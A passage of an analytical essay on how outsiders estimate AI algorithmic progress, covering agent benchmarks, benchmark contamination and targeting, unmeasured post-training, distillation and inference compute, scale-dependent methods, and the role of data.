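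There is a good case for giving these tasks a lot of weight. A government worried about automated hacking or AI research needs to know whether models can carry out long pieces of work, and older tests such as WinoGrande no longer separate the leading models. Learning to train a model to use tools well is also an improvement in methods. If a model can now do useful work where it would previously have failed after a few steps, leaving that out would understate progress.

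The first objection is that evaluators tend to add tests that current models can partly do, since a test on which every model scores zero is uninformative. As *General capability* argues, this makes benchmarks depend on the models they are supposed to measure. Agent benchmarks also favour work with clear, checkable results. METR found that its agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. In METR's November 2026 tests, its staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, according to Newsroom America. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

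The strongest objection to estimating algorithmic progress from agent-heavy measures is that k may be too low for current models, which would make the estimate of progress too high. The slopes come from Llama and Qwen models from 2023 and 2024, before heavy training on agent tasks. A larger model of that kind may gain little on such tasks because it never learned to use tools. An evaluator could check this by running the same agent tasks on several sizes of a recent open model family that had the same agent training. Until then, agent-heavy measures are more useful for showing that models have gained these skills than for estimating how much compute better methods have saved.

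## Can training for the test look like algorithmic progress?

Every capability measure used so far rests on the assumption that a higher score means a more capable model. But developers can also raise scores in ways that add little general ability, and the subtraction then counts the increase as algorithmic progress.

Contamination happens when test questions or close copies of them end up in the training data, often because developers train on text and code from the public internet. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out.

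Benchmark targeting means training for the kind of task a benchmark contains without using its questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 tasks for training models to work at a command line, the skill that the Terminal-Bench benchmark tests. The research team checked these tasks for copies of 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench.

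In selective reporting, the developer publishes the benchmarks and settings that make a model look best, without changing the model itself. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that published scores alone would have put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 at agentic coding, with Fable 5.1 far behind. He doubts that ranking because developers disclose little about the tools, prompts and settings they used. Selective reporting distorts an outsider's estimate only if the estimate relies on scores the developer chose to publish. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself and took the rest from outside sources, which often tested different models with different set-ups.

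### What inflated scores do to the estimate

Practising on test questions or similar tasks takes little compute compared with pre-training. If it raises a model's measured capability by 0.1 units, the compute term, k × ln(compute), hardly changes, so b rises by nearly 0.1, and this rise is counted as algorithmic progress.

Constant inflation does not affect the yearly rate. If every model since 2023 scores 0.1 units too high, b is too high for all of them and its trend stays the same. The estimate is biased only if the inflation changes over time:

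true yearly rise in b = measured yearly rise in b − yearly growth in inflation

The next table applies this to the main estimate from Ho's team, with k at 0.168 and a total capability gain of 0.55 units a year.

| Yearly growth in inflation | True yearly rise in b | Yearly algorithmic progress | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.297 | 5.9× | 54% |
| 0.05 | 0.247 | 4.35× | 49% |
| 0.10 | 0.197 | 3.2× | 44% |
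| 0.15 | 0.147 | 2.4× | 37% |

Inflation would have to grow by about 0.11 units a year, a fifth of the capability trend, to bring the estimate down to the older figure of 3×. If developers instead started filtering test questions out of their training data more carefully, the estimate would be too low.

The fixed-score lines are more vulnerable, because a single model with an inflated score can set a record. Overstating a model's capability by 0.12 units makes that capability seem to need about half as much compute as it really does. Annualising magnifies this error when a line covers only a few months.

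### Do models do better on the benchmarks developers report?

Ho's team looked for inflation by comparing benchmarks that developers had reported scores on with benchmarks they hadn't. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it. They used only benchmarks created in 2024 or later, because unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder. This left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had scores for the most models.

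On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, less than three months of progress at the recent pace. To see how often chance alone would produce such a gap, the team split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each benchmark used to fix the scale. The average p-value was 0.22, so a random split gave a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time.

That result is compatible with no inflation, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a gap large enough to matter. If the gap were real and had opened over three years, inflation would have grown by 0.04 units a year, and progress would be about 4.6× instead of 5.9×. If the gap had opened in a single year, progress that year would have been only about 2.9×. The team measured the size of the gap but not whether it was growing, and the subtraction depends on that growth.

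The test could also miss targeting because a developer can train for a type of task without reporting every benchmark that contains it. For example, OSWorld and OSUniverse both test whether a model can operate a computer through its screen, but only OSWorld is on the reported list. Training for OSWorld would probably raise scores on both, so no gap would appear.

### Equal compute, unequal practice

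Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this more directly in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They took 56 open models that had only been pre-trained and tested them on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. An outsider would normally count that gain as algorithmic progress.

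The researchers then trained every model on the same extra practice data, which for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant, because the older models gained much more from this training. The training took very little compute.

Memorised questions don't explain this well. On two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, evaluators usually check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Scored that way, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as is standard on MMLU, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. When the options weren't listed on MMLU, the newer models' lead nearly vanished. The newer models seem to have been better at answering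 multiple-choice questions without knowing much more.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how far the best score at each level of compute had improved since November 2023. When every model got equal practice, that improvement was about six times smaller. The sixfold reduction can't be applied directly to yearly multipliers, because it compares areas on a graph of accuracy and the models had at most 70 billion parameters. Learning a question format also raises scores only once, but learning to use tools may have given a similar one-time boost more recently, while analysts were measuring faster progress.

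### Contaminated coding tests

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software tasks, in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points that added to their scores.

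OpenAI also had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore probably not score much above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the problem statement left out.

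Contamination distorts capability estimates most near the top of a benchmark's S-shaped curve, where a few extra points imply a large gain in capability. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the useful information in an old, leaked benchmark comes mostly from the few hard questions that remain uncontaminated. But many of the hard questions in SWE-bench Verified were broken.

Contamination seems to be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests, which it had not been given, on 9 of 63 tasks, while the earlier Kimi K3 did so on 1. An AI judge counted these cases, and a model could guess some of the rules. But an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 kept following such a rule even after they had edited the task to contradict it. If contamination rises from one model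 to the next, it biases the estimated yearly rate of algorithmic progress.

The same paper tested four pre-trained models on 20 benchmarks by letting them keep writing after they answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions, including a typo from the original. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last. Models from DeepSeek and Tencent lost about 1.5 points or less. The correction penalizes models for leaked questions they could have solved anyway, but it misses any leak that isn't word for word.

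Outsiders can't easily repeat this test on a closed model, because customers normally get only the version that has been through post-training.

### Can developers train for METR's tasks?

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, raises the same worry about time horizons. The leading models of 2025 had horizons of between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Most came from a collection whose published paper describes each task, and most of the collection's tasks in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could commission similar training tasks, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen its model's horizon. The essay doesn't claim that any developer has done this deliberately. Developers want models that are good at this work anyway, so METR's trend may reflect whatever kinds of work they are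 focusing on.

In the comments, one METR staff member, speaking personally, showed that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the shape of the curve METR fits to each model's results. Another, who helped write the original study, agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people read too much into the measure. Another commenter pointed to six years of data and similar trends on other sets of tasks. These replies make a good case that horizons have grown exponentially. They do less to support the subtraction, which uses the doubling time from the recent period, when targeting was probably strongest.

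METR's data give mixed evidence. If developers had trained narrowly on the old tasks, the new ones METR added in January 2026 should have lowered the horizons of recent models, but GPT-5's rose. The new tasks still come mostly from the same fields, however, so they wouldn't reveal training for those fields in general. Excluding publicly available tasks, by contrast, cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by about two-fifths, though some of that drop may have occurred because the public tasks were easier.

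### When targeted training is a real gain

If training for a type of task makes a model better at real work of that type, then developers can now get that ability with less compute, which is algorithmic progress by definition. Only the part of the gain that disappears outside the benchmark is spurious. Ho takes roughly this view in Epoch AI's newsletter. He thinks benchmark targeting should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent, though he wishes he could be more precise. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who have both forecast AI progress, also lowered their estimates of progress because of targeting.

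Modified copies of existing tests give a rough idea of how much of a model's performance transfers to similar tasks. Lo and Lo's MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. In a replication, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models kept about four-fifths of their original pass rate, and some of the loss may come from modifications that made tasks harder.

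Gains that transfer to a similar test don't necessarily transfer to useful work. In the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the practice meant for MMLU also removed the newer models' lead on the multiple-choice versions of ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, because it taught the older models a format that all three tests shared. WeirdML is better evidence because its unusual tasks differ more from what developers train on, and it shows no clear acceleration.

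### What private and newly written tests fix

New questions remove the simplest kind of contamination, because a model can't have memorised them. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) checks for memorisation in closed models by asking them to fill in missing parts that they should not be able to work out from the rest of the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks.

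A new test can also change how models compare. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for six models on the old and new versions of its coding benchmark.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
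| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third to last. But the new version of the test is harder by design, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average. A harder test also separates strong models from weaker ones, so the drops can't show how much of the old scores came from familiarity with the test.

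Private tests tend to be small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from companies and absent from the public internet, but it has only ten tasks. The top model, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of attempts. Repeating each task many times reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but not in the choice of tasks.

New tests can also be badly made. When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but in July 2026 it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too. Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent targeting either, because a developer can train for programming in general without seeing the questions. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so the test stays private only if the developer keeps the questions out of its training data.

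The biggest gap for an outside analyst is that older models often have no scores on new tests. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls for every leaderboard to publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of questions. To correct the yearly rate, an analyst would need those second scores for both old and new models. If scoring only the clean questions lowered a 2024 model's measured capability by 0.05 units and a 2026 model's by 0.15, inflation would have grown by 0.05 units a year, and the estimated yearly rate would fall from 5.9× to 4.35×. Evaluators can make that comparison only while developers still offer the older models.

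## What happens when compute moves to post-training, distillation and inference?

The formula has one term for compute, and analysts count almost only pre-training in it. That was reasonable while pre-training took nearly all the compute used for a language model. Since late 2024, developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training, into large models that help train smaller ones, and into letting models work longer on each answer. The usual compute figure misses most of this, so the resulting gains tend to end up in the residual.

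### A small budget that grew quickly

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found reasoning techniques that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, while requiring a tiny fraction of the additional compute.

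Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. A developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget, cutting total training cost about ninefold. This counts as algorithmic progress as defined here, since the same capability takes a ninth of the compute. But a developer can make the switch only once, so the gain is a poor basis for predicting the following year's progress.

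Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. The next table starts with 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for reinforcement learning and keeps pre-training compute constant.

| Months | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Total | Reinforcement learning share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
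| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% |

In the first eight months, reinforcement learning compute grows 100-fold while total compute only doubles. If each doubling of reinforcement learning compute adds as much capability as a doubling of pre-training compute, the 100-fold increase adds 0.77 units at k = 0.168, or about 17 months of progress at the recent pace. An analyst who counts only pre-training compute would attribute all 0.77 units to better methods, while one who counts all compute would subtract only 0.11 units for the doubled total. Both would see a burst of algorithmic progress that can't continue, because the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies total compute by 5.5.

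Leaving out reinforcement learning compute inflates estimates of algorithmic progress most while reinforcement learning's share of training compute is rising. If pre-training compute grows 4.5× in a year and reinforcement learning goes from 1% of the total to half, total compute grows 8.9×. Using the total instead of pre-training compute alone lowers the estimate of algorithmic progress from 5.9× to 3.0×.

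Outsiders don't know how far post-training's share of compute has risen at the leading companies. Scher thought post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models in his 2025 data, though he named Grok 4 as an exception. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pre-training the underlying model. Composer 1.5 is a specialised product, so this isn't evidence of what is typical.

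Compute is also harder to estimate from hardware at this stage. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of peak speed during reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pre-training, because much of the work is running the model rather than updating it. Using the pre-training figure for reinforcement learning would overestimate its compute about twofold.

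### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and their successors

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, making it the first GPT generation to use less than its predecessor. Pre-training still improved models, but post-training was the cheaper way to do it. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, performed on or above that trend.

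OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have enough time, experimental compute or good training data, and faced pressure from Anthropic's stronger coding models. The final training run shrank, but total development compute probably didn't. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

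An analyst who assumes that training compute stayed on trend can also underestimate algorithmic progress. GPT-5 is about 0.55 capability units ahead of GPT-4.5. If compute had followed the 4.5× trend, it would have nearly doubled in the five months between the two releases, and the formula would give about 14× algorithmic progress over that period. If GPT-5 instead used half as much compute as GPT-4.5, the formula gives 53×.

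The same problem affects the longer trend. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most 1.55× a year. Combined with the usual capability trend, this implies algorithmic progress of at least 17× a year instead of 5.9×, but some of that apparent progress would come from reinforcement learning compute that the figures omit.

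SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, and that post-training alone therefore drove 18 months of OpenAI's gains. If so, pre-training compute didn't grow across these models, and a calculation that counts only pre-training compute attributes all the improvement to better methods. But o3 may plausibly have used the later GPT-4.1 as its base, and outsiders can't tell which account is right.

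OpenAI has since returned to larger pre-training runs. Its president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as "a new pre-train", according to *GPT-6*, a page that collects statements about the company's models. Epoch AI had forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and it was right. OpenAI called Astra's training run its largest ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI didn't give a figure in FLOP.

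OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark also said that scores on the tests the company tracks during pre-training rose more from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra than they had from earlier models to Sol (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). An analyst who assumed that compute was still flat, as it was in 2024 and 2025, would wrongly credit much of that jump to better methods.

### How much was reasoning training worth?

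In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to express the value of reasoning as an amount of pre-training compute. They fitted a curve relating OpenAI models' benchmark scores to their pre-training compute, and used it to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match its reasoning counterpart, o1, on GPQA Diamond. They also estimated that early reasoning models actually took less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

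They repeated this on two mathematics benchmarks and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, assuming the newer Claude was the older one plus reasoning training. The estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. The method may understate the gain because the models used to draw the curve also differ in their pre-training methods, and improvements in those methods make compute look more valuable than it is.

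About a tenth of the benchmarks with scores for both kinds of model showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, which barely helped with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. The 10× figure comes from benchmarks in mathematics and science, which suit reinforcement learning best.

A single 10× gain during the two and a half years of data behind the 6×-a-year estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* would account for about 2.5× a year. That would leave about 2.4× a year for everything else, which is close to the older pre-training estimates.

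### Has the speed-up faded?

If reinforcement learning started out using very little compute, progress should slow once it takes up a large share of the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, made this argument. Time horizons had recently been doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing roughly 10× a year, compared with about 3× a year before 2024. The post argued that companies had achieved the extra progress with little additional compute, because they were scaling a part of training that had used little, and predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027.

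One commenter thought the slowdown had already begun. On METR's stricter 80% time horizon, growth seemed to return to its earlier pace after o3. The 50% measure showed no such change.

Data from later in 2026 don't show a slowdown. METR's tasks no longer measure the strongest models well, but ECI still covers them. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. That is a gain of about 19 points a year, faster than the 14 points a year that reasoning models had gained until the summer. The forecast still has a year to run, and Fable 5.2 is only one model, but the evidence from the first half of the predicted window is against the forecast.

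In late 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, offered an explanation under which part of the argument could still hold. OpenAI's trend on ECI became about twice as steep in 2024. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead. The frontier therefore seemed to accelerate twice, but each company may have had the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning at a different date.

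This fits the timing better than a single industry-wide speed-up. But nostalgebraist describes OpenAI's trend as roughly linear after its break, which is hard to reconcile with a temporary boost. Scaling up a small budget should steepen the trend for a year or so and then let it flatten again. If the steeper pace has lasted two years, shifting an existing budget can't be the only cause, and OpenAI must also have kept finding better methods, spending more compute, or both.

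### Who pays for the teacher?

Astra was also the first OpenAI model for which earlier models played a significant role in supervising training, and the usual figures leave out the compute used for those earlier models. This omission can be larger with distillation, because the teacher model may have taken far more compute than the small student, and analysts normally count only the student's own training.

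DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, is a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. Ho reports in a newsletter for Epoch AI that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. If BERT took 100 units, DistilBERT took 3, an apparent saving of about 33×. If we also count the compute used to train BERT, the teacher, the total is 103 units and there is no saving. If we divide the teacher's compute among ten students, each student accounts for 13 units, a saving of about 8×. All three figures are valid, but they differ in how much of the teacher's compute they include.

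DistilBERT scored slightly below BERT. It would be excluded from a comparison of the training compute needed to match BERT's score, but if the threshold were slightly lower, it would set a record for the least compute. The measured benefit of distillation therefore depends on how strictly the analyst defines "the same capability".

With recent models it can be hard to tell teacher from student. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, but Ho and Berg note that V3 had itself learned partly from a previous version of R1, built on DeepSeek-V2.5. Counting only V3's own pre-training compute leaves out some of the compute that contributed to its capabilities, while adding up the compute of all these models risks counting some of it twice. Among closed models, a commenter on Scher's post suggested that GPT-5 may have depended on compute OpenAI had already used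 for GPT-4.5, but nobody outside the company can check this.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate, which relates capability to the compute in the final training run, because a distilled model's capability also depends on its teacher's compute. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher calls this exclusion unprincipled for catch-up progress. Scher argues that developers will by default use existing models to build new ones, by copying their outputs, generating data with them or using them to help with research, so estimates of catch-up progress should include these gains.

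Scher is right about catch-up. A government that wants to know how soon a second company can reproduce a dangerous capability should count every shortcut available to that company, including distillation from a teacher model that has already been trained. But Scher acknowledges that developers can restrict access to their models, and Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. A follower that can't query the teacher benefits less from distillation. Ho's exclusion makes more sense for frontier progress, because the first developer to reach a capability has no stronger model to learn from.

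Including distilled models barely changed the team's estimate, but that is weak evidence that distillation is unimportant, because undisclosed distillation may affect both samples.

Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written, creates the same accounting gap. The developer generates it once, often with a larger model, and the compute this takes isn't included in the student's training compute.

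### Adding a term for inference

Inference compute is what a model uses when answering. A reasoning model can score higher simply by thinking longer, with no further training. The subtraction has no term for this, so the extra points go into the residual. To correct for it, the analyst can add one:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + m × ln(inference compute per task) + b

Here m is the capability gained per unit increase in the log of inference compute. Rearranging as before gives:

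algorithmic progress = exp((yearly capability gain − m × ln(yearly inference growth)) / k) ÷ yearly training compute growth

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* scored the same model at five effort settings, which control how long the model reasons. Output speed was similar at all five, so time per task is a fair proxy for inference compute.

The last column of the table assumes that ECI rose by 14 points in the year ending with Astra, with k = 4.5 points and compute growth of 4.5×. As a rough conversion, each point on the Artificial Analysis index counts as two-thirds of an ECI point, because Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 6 points on that index (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and by 4 on ECI.

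| Effort setting | Index score | Minutes per task | Implied yearly algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 5.0× |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 | 3.7× |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 3.7× |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 2.4× |
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 0.6× |

Training compute is the same in every row, but the estimate ranges from 5× to less than 1×. The 14-point gap between low and max effort is more than twice the 6-point gain from one OpenAI model to the next. Analysts usually take the highest score, as Epoch AI does for ECI and Scher did for reasoning models. This is consistent, but it credits newer models for longer thinking that older models never did.

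Returns diminish as effort rises. Going from low to medium adds 9 points for about twice the time, while going from medium to max adds 5 points for about three times the time. From medium to max, m is about 3.1 ECI points. If inference compute per task doubled over a year, the corrected estimate would fall from 5× to 3.1×. If it grew tenfold, the estimate would be about 1×, so training and inference compute would explain the entire gain.

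A tenfold rise is plausible for the period when reasoning models arrived. Ho and Berg found that extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output by 10 to 20 times and contributed about as much to the overall gain as reasoning training. The correction would be smaller now if inference compute per task is no longer growing that fast, and it can also change sign. In September 2026, Astra tied Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index at about 40% of the cost per task. If cost tracks compute, the equal scores understate what Astra achieved, though prices also include each company's profit margin.

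People disagree about whether the calculation should include inference. Scher argues that inference matters little for catastrophic risk, because the cost of a dangerous task is usually small. He cites a study in which language models produced working cyber exploits for about $24 each, which many attackers could easily afford. Rohin Shah replied that training compute was a useful measure because it was a proxy for the cost of getting a given benefit, and that it no longer serves as one for reasoning models. He thinks running costs are large enough to matter for the most demanding work that models can now do.

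Both are right about different tasks. Someone who needs one successful attack can afford to run a model at maximum effort, but a company that wants to replace a department has to pay for every task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that the cost of a fixed capability falls quickly. It responds to Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk and argues that once reinforcement learning nears its limits, longer thinking is the main thing left to scale. Epoch AI agrees that hard new tasks need expensive reasoning at first. An inference correction therefore matters most for a newly released frontier model and less for the cheaper models that later match it.

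An evaluator can avoid estimating m by giving every model the same budget per task, in tokens or dollars, and comparing scores at several budgets. Large budgets still favour newer models, because models from before 2024 weren't trained to reason at length and can't make much use of them, but that part of the advantage comes from better training.

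## Is what remains after the subtraction really algorithmic progress?

Even if an outsider knew every model's training compute exactly and could measure its capability perfectly, attributing the residual to algorithmic progress would assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every run, and that developers would have found it even if their compute hadn't grown. Researchers have challenged both assumptions, and they disagree about how much of the residual has to do with algorithms at all.

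### Savings that grow with scale

Suppose a new method makes the line relating capability to log compute steeper instead of just shifting it. Say k is 0.168 for the old method and 0.21 for the new one, and the two do equally well at 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Compute used with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1× |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.8× |
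| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2× |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5.6× |

Researchers call this scale dependence. If a developer adopts the new method once and then only increases its compute, by 4.5× a year, an analyst who subtracts with the old slope will report algorithmic progress of about 1.5× every year, while one who uses the new slope will report none.

Something like this may explain much of the progress that outsiders have measured. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They started with a small modern Transformer and undid recent improvements to its design and training one at a time. The most effective improvement made training 1.87 times as efficient, and some made almost no difference. Multiplying the separate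 effects of four improvements gave 3.43×, but undoing all four together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, apparently because the older parts worked better with each other than with modern ones. The team then added the switch to Transformers, measured at the same small scale, and published estimates for better data and other changes it hadn't tested, for a total of about 76×.

To find the rest, the team trained Transformers and LSTMs, the kind of network that led language modelling before the Transformer, at a range of sizes. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the avoidable loss (the part above the minimum any model can reach) by about 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM. An LSTM therefore needs about 24 times as much compute to match the improvement a Transformer gets from 10 times as much, so the Transformer's compute advantage grows about 2.4× with each tenfold increase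 in its compute.

According to Epoch AI's newsletter, an earlier version of the paper found that the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gave an efficiency gain of more than 20,000×, or 2.23× a year. The revised version extrapolates only to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the frontier of 2023, and gets 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. On a log scale, 88% of this gain comes from two changes that help more at larger scales. One is the move to Transformers, and the other is a correction in 2022, when researchers realised that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on.

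The size of these gains is much less certain than their direction. No run used more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷, so the figure for 10²³ extrapolates the lines by at least five orders of magnitude. Scale dependence might change over that range. If the gap between the two slopes were 25% wider or narrower, the revised total could range from 485× to 35,860×. The team ran its final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips and found little earlier work on scaling up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. It also cites one study in which Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech, and another that found little difference on translation.

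The paper also shows how much measured progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues took a sequence of increasingly large Transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. These models became 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but they stayed exactly twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so their progress by that measure was zero.

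The switch to Transformers can't have inflated the 6× a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which covers models from 2023 onwards, when every leading developer already used them. But newer methods could have inflated it if their advantage also grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts kept growing with compute. It was 7× at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20× at only 10²⁰ in the other. Reinforcement learning for reasoning also seems to work badly on small models, although nobody has measured its savings across scales. If capability now rises faster with compute for closed developers' methods than for Llama's, some of the 6× is the effect of compute.

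Scale dependence can't explain all of the gains, though. Capabilities rose quickly in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and methods that work better at larger scale only improve when compute grows. Some improvements also help less as training runs get larger. Forethought cites a study of data filtering (removing low-quality text before training), which found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

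When the lines are not parallel, algorithmic gains also differ between leaders and followers. Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of better algorithms may have brought a gain of only about 20× at around 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32× that hardware gained over ten years under Moore's law. A rate measured at the frontier may therefore be a poor guide to what someone with a small cluster can do.

### Algorithms, data or engineering?

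Ho's best guess is that recent algorithmic progress has been 10× a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs differ in several ways, but Ho doubts that the differences are worth a factor of a million. He thinks better data explains much of the rest.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the fullest case for this view. He argues that, apart from reinforcement learning, few recent changes to algorithms have mattered much. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better, and he attributes the difference almost entirely to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.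 Developers also pay experts to write such material. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply it, each have yearly revenue of about $1 billion.

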